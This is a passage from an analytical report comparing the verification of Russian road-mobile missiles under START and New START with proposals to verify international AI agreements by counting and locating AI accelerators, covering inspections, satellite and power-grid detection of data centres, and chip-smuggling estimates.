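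A hidden stock would also have become less reliable as its solid-fuel missiles aged. To keep relying on them, the owner would eventually have had to test some or replace them. Other countries could detect a test flight, and new missiles from Votkinsk had to pass the American monitors.

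## What New START removed, kept and added

The United States and Russia signed New START on 8 April 2010, four months after START expired, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. It abolished restricted areas, deployment areas, displays on request, factory monitors and nearly all notices of launcher movements. It still required launchers to belong to a declared base and still allowed inspections. It also required serial numbers on every ICBM, submarine-launched missile and heavy bomber, whereas START had required them only on missiles for mobile launchers.

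### The rules side by side

The New START column in this table follows the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which officials wrote to explain the treaty to the Senate.

| Subject | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Overall limits | 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers; 6,000 warheads | 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 1,550 warheads; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not |
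| Separate limit on mobile ICBMs | 1,100 warheads | None |
| Home area for launchers | Restricted area of at most 5 sq km | Basing area of any size |
| Launchers in one home area | At most ten, all for one type of missile | No limit |
| Area for patrols and training | Deployment area of at most 125,000 sq km | No limit |
| Reasons to leave the home area | Routine movements, relocations and dispersals | Any |
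| Notice of a move to another base | At least 24 hours before departure and within 48 hours after arrival | Within five days after the declared data change |
| Transit of spares | 30 days at most; notice within 48 hours after completion | 30 days at most; notice within five days after the declared data change |
| Exercise dispersals | Two in two years, 30 days each; notice within 18 hours | No limit and no notice |
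| Operational dispersals | Notice within 18 hours; right to suspend other notices and inspections | No special rules |
| Displays for satellites | Seven requests a year | None on request |
| Spares for mobile forces | At most 250 missiles and 110 launchers | No cap on missiles; launchers count toward the 800 |
| Missile factories | Permanent monitors at the gate | Notice 48 hours before a solid-fuel missile leaves |
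| Serial numbers | Missiles for mobile launchers | All ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers |
| Yearly inspections | 15 for declared numbers and secret assembly, ten for warheads, and some others | Ten at operating bases and eight elsewhere |
| Launchers in the field during an inspection | Recalled within 24 hours for a check of numbers | No recall |
| Destruction of mobile missiles | Inspectors could watch | Inspectors could examine the remains of some |
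| Destruction of mobile launchers | By agreed procedures | By simpler agreed procedures |

### Based in one place, located anywhere

Article IV of New START required each side to base its deployed launchers only at ICBM bases, but did not restrict where the launchers could be on a given day. A base for mobile launchers consisted of one maintenance facility and one or more basing areas, which held the launchers' garages. The treaty set no outer boundary for a base.

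START did not define "based", which caused trouble when Russia housed SS-25 launchers outside their restricted areas. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* interprets the word to mean that a base supports a missile's routine daily operations over the long term. It compares launchers that leave for the field with submarines and bombers that leave their bases, and defends their freedom to move by arguing that mobile missiles in the field can survive an attack and are therefore stabilising.

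As a result, sightings became less useful as evidence of violations. Under START, a photograph of a launcher outside its deployment area usually indicated a violation. Under New START, a launcher 3,000 km from its base could be on a lawful patrol, and its owner did not have to explain why it was there.

If Russia had again housed launchers away from their bases for years during building work, the United States could still have argued that Russia was basing them in the wrong place, but its case would have been weaker than in 2005. New START did not list permitted reasons for leaving or assign launchers to a small area, so the argument would have depended entirely on where the launchers' crews got their daily support.

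START banned hiding weapons from satellites but exempted concealment at ICBM bases and in deployment areas. New START had no deployment areas, and its exemption listed only bases and weatherproof shelters. Read literally, that might have forbidden crews to put camouflage nets over launchers away from base. According to the American analysis, however, the treaty permits launchers to operate unhampered in the field, which suggests that nets were allowed. Making launchers patrol in plain view would also have defeated the purpose of a mobile missile.

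New START also allowed empty launchers to be kept anywhere on a base. START had kept them out of restricted areas, so inspectors could treat every launcher there as deployed. Under New START, a launcher's status depended on whether it held a missile. If crews removed a missile for repairs, both the missile and the launcher became non-deployed, and the country had five days to report the change. A country with 705 deployed missiles and bombers could therefore have met the limit of 700 by unloading five launchers, although all five would still have counted toward the separate limit of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers.

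### The notices that survived

New START's section on movement notices has six paragraphs, and none covers a mobile launcher. One requires notice before a solid-fuel missile leaves its factory. Another covers missiles that Russia sends to or from its leased test range in Kazakhstan. The other four concern visits and large exercises by heavy bombers.

Each country still had to report any change in a launcher's declared data within five days, giving the number and type of items, the date, the location and any serial numbers. This rule covered permanent moves from one base to another, but the report came only after the move.

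Suppose again that two launchers leave Base A on 10 June and reach Base B on 20 June. Under START, the other side would have had at least a day's warning and, afterwards, a record of where the launchers had been along the way. Under New START, it may not be notified until 25 June, assuming the owner changes the launchers' home base on arrival, and it never receives their intermediate positions. An analyst with a photograph of a missile truck on a highway on 15 June therefore has no notified position to compare it with.

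New START also let the owner delay changing the launchers' home base. START allowed 25 days for a relocation, but under New START the two launchers could spend the summer in the field while still listed at Base A.

Neither treaty required notification of a launcher's training patrol, but under START the launcher had to stay inside a known area and could be recalled.

New START's rules for missiles were broader in one respect. The factory notice applied to every solid-fuelled ICBM and submarine-launched missile, including American ones, and gave each missile's serial number at least 48 hours before it left the plant. The other side could then point a satellite at the plant, but with no one at the gate, it would have had to detect any unreported missile on its own. Launchers required no advance notice. They became subject to the treaty when they left the factory, and the owner then had five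 days to report them.

The two sides still sent each other more than 1,700 notices in the treaty's first 11 months, according to the Congressional Research Service, or about five a day. That total gives little information about mobile launchers in particular, because it includes notices for every missile sent for repair and every bomber that made a long visit.

### A visit to a mobile base

New START replaced START's many kinds of inspection with two. Each side could make ten Type One inspections a year at bases for ICBMs, submarines and bombers. These inspections checked both declared numbers and warheads, which START had handled in separate visits. Each side could also make eight Type Two inspections a year, mostly at depots, repair shops, test ranges and places where the other side destroyed weapons.

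In a hypothetical inspection of Base A, which has 36 launchers, the inspecting side gives at least 32 hours' notice before its team lands, twice as much as under START. Within four hours of landing, the team names the base it will inspect. An hour after that, the owner may no longer take launchers out of the basing areas or start work on warheads. The owner must bring the team to the base within 24 hours after the team names it.

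An escort first had to tell the team how many of the base's deployed missiles were present. START would have required the absent launchers to return to be counted. Under New START, if fewer than half of the missiles were present (17 or fewer at a base with 36), the team could instead go ahead with the inspection, choose another site served by the same airport, or fly home without using up an inspection from its quota.

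In 2009, American negotiators proposed recalling only launchers that had left shortly before inspectors named the base, but even that compromise is missing from the final text. A government could have made every inspection at a base less useful, without breaking a rule, by keeping more than half of its launchers in the field. The inspectors' only remedy would have been to go to a different site.

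At the base, the owner gives the team a diagram showing where each launcher is and states how many warheads are on each missile. The team then chooses what to inspect. It may pick one deployed launcher and one garage that the owner has declared empty. It counts the launcher's warheads, which are covered, from no more than five metres away. It may also search the maintenance facility.

START's inspectors could check every garage in one restricted area. A New START inspection was meant partly to confirm how many launchers were at the base, but in the basing areas the team had to rely on its two spot checks. If 24 launchers are at the base and 12 garages are supposedly empty, the team has a one-in-12 chance, or about 8 percent, of finding a surplus launcher hidden in one of those 12. Under START, inspectors checking one of the base's four restricted areas would have had a 25 percent chance of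 finding it.

Inspectors also read fewer serial numbers on deployed missiles. At each site, they could read the number on one deployed missile of their choice and on every spare. Even if an inspecting country used all ten of its yearly Type One inspections on missile bases, it would have checked the numbers of only ten deployed missiles. An owner rotating surplus launchers through its garages would have avoided detection more easily than under START, when inspectors could compare all the missiles in a restricted area with the list.

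Inspectors did learn more from the warhead check under New START. START's inspectors had confirmed only that a missile carried no more warheads than the number assigned to its type, whereas New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. The owner had to declare a figure for every missile at the base before it knew which one the inspectors would choose, so any false figure might be discovered.

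### Why the negotiators could drop so much

Article II of START, in the text published by the State Department, set sublimits, including 1,100 warheads on mobile ICBMs and 154 heavy ICBMs. New START dropped all of these sublimits. A missile on a truck counted as one toward the limit of 700, the same as a missile in a silo or on a submarine, and each side could choose its own mix.

New START also dropped the cap on spare missiles, which mattered more for the factory monitors. Under START, the monitors at Votkinsk had helped the United States check that cap. In the New START talks, the United States at first wanted to keep the monitors, while Russia saw no remaining limit for them to check. The treaty's text largely supports Russia's view, since Russia could have built 500 extra missiles without exceeding any limit, as long as it did not load them onto too many launchers.

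The monitors would still have been useful because their count would have shown whether Russia was reporting all its new missiles, and a secret force would have to start with unreported ones. But Russia would have been accepting foreign monitors at a working factory, while the United States was not producing a mobile ICBM and had no comparable plant to open.

According to the Congressional Research Service, both governments also hoped to reduce the cost and complexity of the old rules and their interference with military operations. The Bush administration had wanted to go further and limit only declared warheads, with an annex to preserve some of START's monitoring. Russia preferred a formal treaty with detailed definitions and limits on missiles and bombers as well. In April 2009 Presidents Obama and Medvedev agreed to negotiate one, and both delegations included former START inspectors.

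The Obama administration argued that simpler rules would be enough partly because of the 15 years of START. By 2010 each side had seen the other's bases, measured its missiles and learned its routines, so it could more easily recognise an odd new building or an unfamiliar truck. But that knowledge would have gone out of date, especially as Russia replaced its SS-25s with newer missiles.

Experience was a better reason to simplify inspections than to drop deployment-area boundaries, because an analyst who knows exactly what a Russian mobile launcher looks like still cannot tell from one photograph whether a particular launcher has been declared.

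### The dispute in 2010

Critics focused on mobile missiles as soon as the text was public. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010), by a working group the conservative think tank set up to brief the Senate, argued that the treaty had "eviscerated" inspections of mobile ICBMs and could not expose large-scale cheating. It said checks should become stricter as forces shrink, because each hidden weapon then matters more.

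For example, if Russia had hidden 25 missiles with four warheads each, the extra 100 warheads would have equalled less than 2 percent of START's warhead limit but more than 6 percent of New START's.

Administration officials answered that the rules suited the treaty's limits. The Congressional Research Service made a similar argument but did not judge whether the treaty could be verified well enough. It distinguished the information a government needs to check compliance with a treaty from everything its intelligence agencies would like to know, and warned against judging one treaty by the monitoring designed for another.

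This is a good defence of removing the factory monitors, because the limit on spares had gone. It does not justify removing displays or restricted areas, which had helped each side count deployed launchers, because New START still limited those launchers. The better defence of removing the restricted areas is that they made launchers easier to attack. That defence is weaker for displays, which lasted six hours and had done little harm to Russia's ability to hide its force in a crisis.

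The Heritage group was right that New START ended displays, factory monitoring and the limits on areas, but several of the group's more alarming claims do not match the treaty's text.

Under New START, mobile launchers could travel anywhere in the country, but they could be based only at declared ICBM bases. The basing rule could help expose a secret force, which would need workshops and long-term housing that satellites might notice. It was much less useful for finding a single launcher in a forest.

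**Inspections no longer came at short notice.** The group complained that the owner had 24 hours to prepare a site after inspectors named it, compared with nine under START. But START had already allowed 24 hours for checks of numbers at mobile bases, and under both treaties the owner had to stop removing missiles and launchers after one hour. The more serious change was the longer notice before inspectors landed. An owner could have up to 37 hours to move missiles and launchers out, compared with 21 under START, counting that notice, the four hours to name a site and the hour before removals had to stop.

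Inspectors could not count the warheads on launchers in a maintenance facility, so Russia could have parked a few suspicious launchers there before a visit. The Heritage Foundation argued that Russia could exempt its whole mobile force by calling its bases maintenance facilities. But each base had only one such facility, and its deployed launchers had to be based in separate basing areas. Inspectors could also search the maintenance facility for undeclared items.

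**New START prescribed a full set of steps for destroying a mobile launcher and did not let the owner substitute its own.** But it dropped START's requirement to cut 0.78 metres off the vehicle's frame, and the owner could reuse the chassis for other purposes. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) describes the treaty's rules for removing weapons from the count as far less demanding than START's.

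New START no longer let inspectors watch the destruction of mobile missiles. Instead, the owner had to collect the remains of at least half of the solid-fuel missiles it destroyed each year and present them for inspection in two batches. Russia could have shown inspectors the same debris twice, but this would have been risky because they could read the serial numbers of destroyed missiles. Half was a minimum, not the limit the group described, since inspectors could examine other remains during a 30-day window. A larger weakness was that a country that blew up a missile had no motor casing it was required to display.

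The group also cited Russia's undeclared "break-in" area for new launchers as evidence that similar cheating would now go unnoticed, partly because the factory monitors were gone. But those monitors had watched a missile plant and had never counted launchers leaving the separate factory that built them, and the United States had discovered the practice without their help. Of the measures New START removed, the area limits are the one that might have helped, because they would have made a new launcher on a distant road look out of place.

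### Spare missiles and trains

Christopher Ford, a former US official, made two narrower objections in his New Paradigms Forum article of April 2010. He pointed out that the limits applied to deployed missiles and to launchers, so each side could own any number of missiles for reloading its launchers, with any number of warheads on them.

Ford was right that New START did not cap spare missiles, though each side still had to declare its spares by location and give each one a serial number. The treaty's articles contain none of START's rules on distant depots, rapid reload or the number of spares at a base, so a country could have stored a reload missile for every launcher at the launcher's own base.

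New START allowed non-deployed missiles only at certain listed kinds of facility or in transit between facilities for up to 30 days at a time. A spare missile waiting beside a launcher in a forest would have been in neither situation, so Ford went too far in suggesting that a truck with spare missiles could lawfully follow a launcher around. An owner could have claimed that the spare had stopped there in transit, but only for 30 days.

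The second objection concerned rail-mobile launchers. The treaty defined a mobile launcher as a launching mechanism together with the "self-propelled device" that carries it. Ford argued that because a railway wagon needs a locomotive to move it, a rail-mobile launcher might fall outside the limits altogether, perhaps even with a missile on board.

That reading is possible but strained. The treaty's general definition of an ICBM launcher covered any device "intended or used to contain, prepare for launch, and launch" an ICBM. The limits of 700 and 800 used that broader term, so a wagon that could do those things would have counted. When the Senate approved the treaty in December 2010, it recorded its understanding that rail-mobile launchers would fall under the limits.

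Ford had a stronger point about the treaty's practical rules. The provisions on basing areas, garages and the destruction of mobile launchers all used the narrower definition, so it was unclear how inspectors would have checked a missile train. The two sides would have had to settle this in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's body for disputes, but neither deployed a missile train while the treaty was in force.

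Neither Ford and the Heritage group nor the treaty's supporters could show whether Russia was hiding mobile missiles. The Heritage Foundation pointed to the SS-16, an early Soviet mobile ICBM that the Reagan administration suspected Moscow of deploying secretly. The United States never settled that question with satellites and other sensors. The case shows how long such a doubt can last, but START's inspectors would not have settled it either if the missiles had been away from declared sites.

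### Suspension and expiry

Both sides met New START's limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018. In early 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, the longest extension it allowed. They had already paused inspections in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

New START had no equivalent of START's operational dispersal, which let a country suspend inspections in a crisis, but it did let a country temporarily exempt a site from inspection in exceptional circumstances. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* gives a natural disaster and an air base busy with military operations as examples. It says that exemptions should be infrequent and that the contingency operations behind them should be unrelated to the US-Russian strategic relationship. In August 2022 Russia used the clause to exempt all its inspectable sites at once, and inspections never resumed.

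In February 2023 Russia suspended the whole treaty but promised to stay within its numerical limits. It stopped sending data and most notifications, and the United States later withheld its own in response. Russia's last regular data update described its forces as of September 2022. For the treaty's final three years, the numerical limits still covered mobile missiles, but each side had almost none of the agreed means of checking the other's compliance.

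New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. In September 2025 President Putin had offered to observe the numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same, but he did not offer to resume inspections or notifications. Each government would have had to count the other's launchers on its own.

Now that the treaty has ended, the United States counts Russian mobile missiles mainly with satellites and other intelligence. Analysts can still watch known bases, count garages and look for trucks on the roads, but they no longer have a legal right to ask which launchers belong to a base. The treaty's ban on interfering with satellites has also ended.

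The old list of serial numbers becomes less useful each year because the American copy omits every missile that has left Votkinsk since the notices stopped. If inspectors return and find an unfamiliar number, it may belong to a new missile that Russia had no duty to report. A future treaty would have to begin with a new declaration of all existing missiles, and the other side would again have to decide how much of it to believe.

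The United States and Russia announce launches of ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles in advance under a 1988 agreement that did not depend on New START. These notices show when a test removes a missile from the stock, but not how many new missiles the factory has added.

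## How far AI accelerators resemble missile launchers

Several proposals for international agreements on AI would count accelerators much as START counted missile launchers. Accelerators are chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The best-known examples are Nvidia's H100, its newer Blackwell chips, and Google's TPUs. Developers of the most capable models use tens or hundreds of thousands of them.

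Training takes chips, electricity, data and algorithms, and a treaty could in principle track any of these. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, prefer chips because electricity has many other uses, while data and algorithms take up very little space. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that the chips are specialised and come from a narrow supply chain. They argue that governments could rule out secret, dangerous AI development if they could account for nearly all the chips and verify how those chips were being used.

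### Chips, servers and racks

Owners rarely run one accelerator alone. They install several in a server and stack servers in a steel cabinet called a rack.

| Item | Size and weight | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 chip | Fits in one hand | 0.7 kW |
| Server with eight H100s | 36 cm high, 48 cm wide, 90 cm deep; about 130 kg | 10.2 kW |
| Rack with 72 Blackwell chips | A tall cabinet; about 1.4 tonnes | About 120 kW |

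By comparison, an SS-25 missile weighs about 45 tonnes without its truck.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that each H100 in use needs about 1.6 kW, compared with 1.2 kW for an average American household. The estimate includes cooling and accounts for servers seldom drawing their maximum power.

The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Chip companies do not consistently publish their sales, so Epoch AI estimates them mainly from revenue, prices and analysts' reports. In most of the ranges it gives in *AI Chip Sales*, the high end is about twice the low end. The figures for Nvidia are firmer because the company disclosed that it had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and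 3 million Blackwells by October 2025. The total has grown quickly since then. Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

### The argument from launchers to chips

The case for borrowing START's rules rests on six features that made mobile launchers possible to limit:

1. Launchers were few and easy to tell apart from other equipment.
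2. Their owners could confine them to set areas without making them useless.
3. The other side could see them, or at least their bases, from outside.
4. New missiles came from very few factories.
5. Governments owned and commanded them.
6. Governments could tolerate revealing where they were based.

If accelerators share these features, similar rules should work for them. If they share only some, some of the rules could still work, because different START rules depended on different features. Factory monitoring, for example, depended on there being few factories, but not on launchers being visible in the field.

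*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an early and fairly optimistic comparison, concluded that the main foreseeable problems of verifying compliance with an AI treaty would be no worse than those nuclear arms control had managed. This depended on governments first developing secure ways to inspect AI hardware and setting up a limited inspection system that they could later expand. The conclusion covered only training that uses thousands of specialised chips.

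Baker found no known major failure of verification under the INF Treaty, START or New START. This is weaker evidence for verification than it may seem, because neither side is widely thought to have tried the most serious violation, keeping far more weapons than the treaties allowed, and nobody knows whether inspectors would have caught it.

### Millions of small items

Accelerators outnumber the 243 road-mobile launchers in the Kataev paper by about 82,000 to one. Broadcom shipped about 8,700 chips a day in the third quarter of 2026.

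Inspectors can check large numbers of chips at a declared site by sampling. Suppose a data centre lists 100,000 chips by serial number, and the owner has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips picked at random from the list, the chance that all 300 are present is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. They would need roughly the same sample for a site with a million chips if 1 percent were missing.

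Sampling is less useful for judging the worldwide total, because a dangerous number of chips may be a tiny share of it. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s, roughly 0.1 percent of the world's stock, could complete a very large training run of 10^27 operations in two years. A 1 percent error in a count of 243 launchers would be two or three launchers, but the same error in a count of accelerators could leave ten clusters of that size uncounted.

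START's inspectors could rule out some rooms and vehicles as too small. Inspectors looking for AI accelerators could hardly do the same, because an eight-chip server fits in the back of a car.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 literature review, notes the related objection that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. This matters more for comparisons with nuclear materials than with START, whose inspectors recognised missiles mainly by their size, although size does not work well for identifying chips either.

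AI accelerators are also harder to define than mobile launchers. A mobile launcher has one purpose, but the distinction between an AI accelerator and a powerful gaming graphics card is partly a matter of definition. Scher and Thiergart adopt the criteria in US export controls, which are based on a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size and whether the maker markets it for data centres. The US government has already had to revise these criteria once. If developers learned to train large models on many gaming cards, a treaty would have to cover consumer hardware or leave a large gap.

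Accelerators also differ in speed, so a simple count would treat an old chip and a new one as equal. Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. START similarly assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile. The conversion for chips is rougher because their real performance also depends on the task.

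### Chips that work best in one place

Accelerators are much easier to count than mobile launchers in one respect, because they do their most valuable work in fixed buildings, while launchers had to move around to survive.

In ordinary training, the chips process a batch of data, combine their results, update the model and repeat. They exchange data so often that developers prefer to put them all in one building. By Parshall's figures, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 160 MW, along with cooling equipment and fast network connections, so its operators could not move it into a forest for a week as a missile crew can move a mobile launcher.

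A rule that kept accelerators in listed buildings would burden a large developer much less than a similar rule would have burdened a missile force. A treaty on accelerators could omit deployment areas, an exemption for camouflage, and a right to disperse in a crisis.

Owners would still need to move chips for delivery, repair and resale. Epoch AI found that developers stopped using leading chips for the largest models a median of 3.9 years after release, and many chips then go on to other work. If each of 20 million chips moved only once every four years, there would be nearly 14,000 moves a day. Under New START, the two sides exchanged about five notices a day on all subjects. Notices about accelerators would therefore have to cover whole shipments and go through automated systems.

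### Large clusters and small ones

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 MW, mainly by their cooling equipment. It equates 10 MW with about 10,000 H100s, though at Parshall's 1.6 kW per chip the number would be closer to 6,000. By September 2026, Epoch AI had used satellite pictures, building permits and company documents to map 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. But most of the owners were not trying to hide their sites, unlike a government breaking a treaty.

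Such a government could divide its chips among smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of replacing one cluster of 100,000 H100s with 20 clusters of 5,000. Each would draw about 6 MW, too little for satellites to detect reliably. They argue that a state determined to cheat could afford this even if it made training 30 percent more expensive.

Distributed training makes this possible. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and the sites then exchange and combine the results. Because they communicate much less often than chips in an ordinary cluster, they can use slower connections. The main constraint is that every site needs enough memory for a complete copy of the model. Parshall's simulations found that splitting the work added little to the total computation unless there were many sites with little memory and slow links.

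Parshall asks how small the sites could become before nobody could find them, starting with 16 H100s, the largest cluster that one draft treaty would leave unregistered. Such a cluster would use about 26 kW with cooling, as much as 20 homes, so it would stand out on a household's electricity meter. About 943,000 American commercial buildings use at least that much on average, but nearly all of them use far more at some hours than at others, while a training cluster runs day and night. In a sample of 796 larger buildings, only six had an average load above 90 percent of their peak in a typical month.

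Electricity companies already look for hidden loads of this size. To find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, the British Columbia utility BC Hydro compared the power entering parts of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded. Parshall estimates there were about 4,000 such sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kW. BC Hydro eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

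A careful violator would put the chips behind the meter of a factory or large office that already uses much more power than the chips do. Inspectors would then have to visit sites that could be hiding chips. In many of Parshall's scenarios, the United States would need roughly as many visits as it already makes for workplace safety, about 30,000 a year.

Spreading the chips more widely also gives inspectors more to find. If ten hidden clusters are among 100,000 possible buildings, inspectors choosing at random need to visit about 26,000 buildings for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If there are 100 clusters, inspectors need to visit only about 3,000. These figures hold only if inspectors recognise a cluster when they see it.

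Monitoring electricity use is better suited to catching a company than a government. Parshall is mainly concerned with private groups and leaves off-grid power for later work. A government that wanted to cheat could falsify the grid data it handed over. Satellites cannot read electricity meters, so other countries could not check that data the way the United States checked Soviet missile bases, by photographing them without Moscow's help. A government could also use its own generators. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to supply tens of megawatts or more.

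Unlike a hidden SS-25, a small cluster of AI chips will probably become more useful each year as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 20,000 H100s today would need about 2,200 in two years and draw less than 4 MW. Parshall uses a slower rate, a factor of 1.5 a year, for a world where a treaty restricts research. The same run would then need about 8,900 chips and 14 MW in two years, and satellites could probably still find the cluster.

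Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as fewer chips are needed to pose a danger. The need for fixed power and cooling therefore makes chips easier to find for now, but only in the largest clusters, and this advantage may not last.

### What a count of chips leaves open

A trained model can run on far fewer chips than training it required. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, needs about 1,000 GB of memory if each parameter takes up one byte. It would fit on sixteen H100s, which have 1,280 GB in total. Those chips could serve only a limited number of users, but someone planning a cyberattack may not need many.

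Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, but acknowledge that an advanced model may be dangerous on a smaller scale. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping such a model's parameters in a few very secure places. Once somebody leaks or publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can make another copy. Missiles had no equivalent problem, because each new SS-25 had to leave the Votkinsk plant.

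Counting chips also does not show what they are used for. An inspector who found an SS-25 knew its purpose, but the same accelerator can serve a hospital one day and help train a prohibited model the next. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) criticizes the nuclear comparison more broadly, arguing that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that nobody has a similar way to detect harmful outcomes from AI before they happen.

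A chip is a physical object with a location and a serial number, so a count could support a limit on how much computing power each side has, even though it would not prove that AI is safe. START similarly limited launchers without establishing what either government planned to do with them.

### Few factories, but a large existing stock

New accelerators come from very few places. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading ones. Three companies make most of the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that fabricate the most advanced chips. In Baker's 2023 comparison, this concentration is an advantage over nuclear materials, whose sources and processing plants are more widely spread.

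Because accelerator production is concentrated, START's factory monitoring is one of the more promising precedents for tracking chips. Inspectors would still have to monitor more than one site, because chips go through packaging, testing and installation in servers before they reach a data centre. China's Huawei has a separate supply chain, which made about 6 percent of accelerators in 2025. A treaty that covered only TSMC and its suppliers would leave out Huawei's chips.

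Koopmanschap and Barten think factories for the most advanced chips are too large and complex to build in secret today. If monitoring broke down, governments could stop production at the few known factories, but that would not account for the chips that already exist.

START was also weak against missiles hidden before the first declaration, but the gap is much larger for accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners.

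These older chips would become a smaller share of the total if a treaty tracked all new ones. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If that continued, untracked chips that made up 10 percent of the stock one year would make up about 3 percent the next. But until they wore out, they would provide as much computing power as before, and better algorithms would make that power more useful.

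### Private owners and legal resale

Soviet missiles belonged to one government and were operated by one military service, whereas most accelerators belong to companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, so the company that owns a chip may know little about what the chip is used for.

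A government would have to require private owners to report their chips before it could declare all the chips in its country. The closest nuclear precedent is civilian safeguards, under which international inspectors visit power plants and other sites, many run by private companies. START needed nothing similar for missiles in service.

Five companies' records would cover most of the world's computing power, which makes the first part of the count easier. The other owners are harder to count because servers, unlike missiles, have a second-hand market. An owner can lawfully sell a used server to a dealer, who can sell it again, and a register would have to record each sale.

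### Evidence from smuggling

Chip smuggling into China provides some evidence of how easily accelerators go missing. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist argued that smuggling was large enough to undermine the controls significantly. Their median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a 90 percent range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000.

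A later estimate, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts smuggling through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of China's AI computing power, and enough for 33 clusters of the size in Parshall's example.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists said had gone missing or left the legal market, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered this total for allegations that might be wrong and raised it for undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling had been detected. The median estimate was about 530,000.

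The other method, which follows the CNAS approach, multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would account for 120,000 chips. Applying this method to both years and adding chips that bypassed these sellers gave a median of about 700,000.

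The two results are close, but both depend heavily on guesses. Epoch AI based its assumption about undetected smuggling partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be quite different from the rate for smuggling. Two unproven cases make up almost 90 percent of the computing power in its list of alleged diversions.

The larger of the two cases is a US Justice Department indictment of several employees of the server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors accuse them of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through another company and allege that many went on to China. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. The smaller case, involving Hao Global, ended in a plea deal, which states that 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China.

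The other large case is closer to a treaty inspection. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equal to about 86,000. Comparing deliveries with stock on hand revealed a gap of about 50,000 chips, much as START's accounts might have revealed missing missiles. The comparison did not show where the chips had gone or whether anyone had broken the law.

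Smuggling under export controls is only indirect evidence of how well a treaty would work. China never agreed to the American rules, selling the restricted chips is legal there, and no international register records where each chip should be. A treaty that China had signed could give it a reason to help with enforcement. Still, tens of thousands of accelerators can apparently leave known supply chains before the authorities act. START's inspectors were looking for far fewer objects, which were not for sale.

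### Telling others where the chips are

Disclosing the locations of the largest data centres would reveal little, because outsiders have already mapped many of them. Owners have more reason to worry about inspectors seeing what is inside, such as a company's models and training methods.

Governments might also fear that disclosing their data centres would give an enemy a list of targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear bases despite a similar risk. Disclosing a mobile-missile base, however, was tolerable partly because the launchers could leave it in a crisis. A data centre cannot be moved, so it is more like a silo. Both sides disclosed their silos too, but silos were hardened against attack, and a government could fire its missiles before an enemy's arrived. The owner of a data centre would have to rely on deterrence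 or physical protection.

Military and intelligence agencies would probably object most to inspections. Scher and Thiergart warn that a rule requiring inspections of every medium-sized or large data centre would cover some that run classified government networks, even if those centres contained no accelerators. They see this as a reason to track the chips themselves. Tracking chips would spare data centres without accelerators, but a classified site with them would still need either inspectors or an exemption, and an exempt site would be an obvious place to hide more chips.

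## Rules for where accelerators may be and how they move

Most plans for tracking chips start with a list of the fixed buildings that house them, because chips are most valuable when used there. The plans differ mainly in what an owner has to do when chips leave one of these buildings.

### Gathering chips into declared sites

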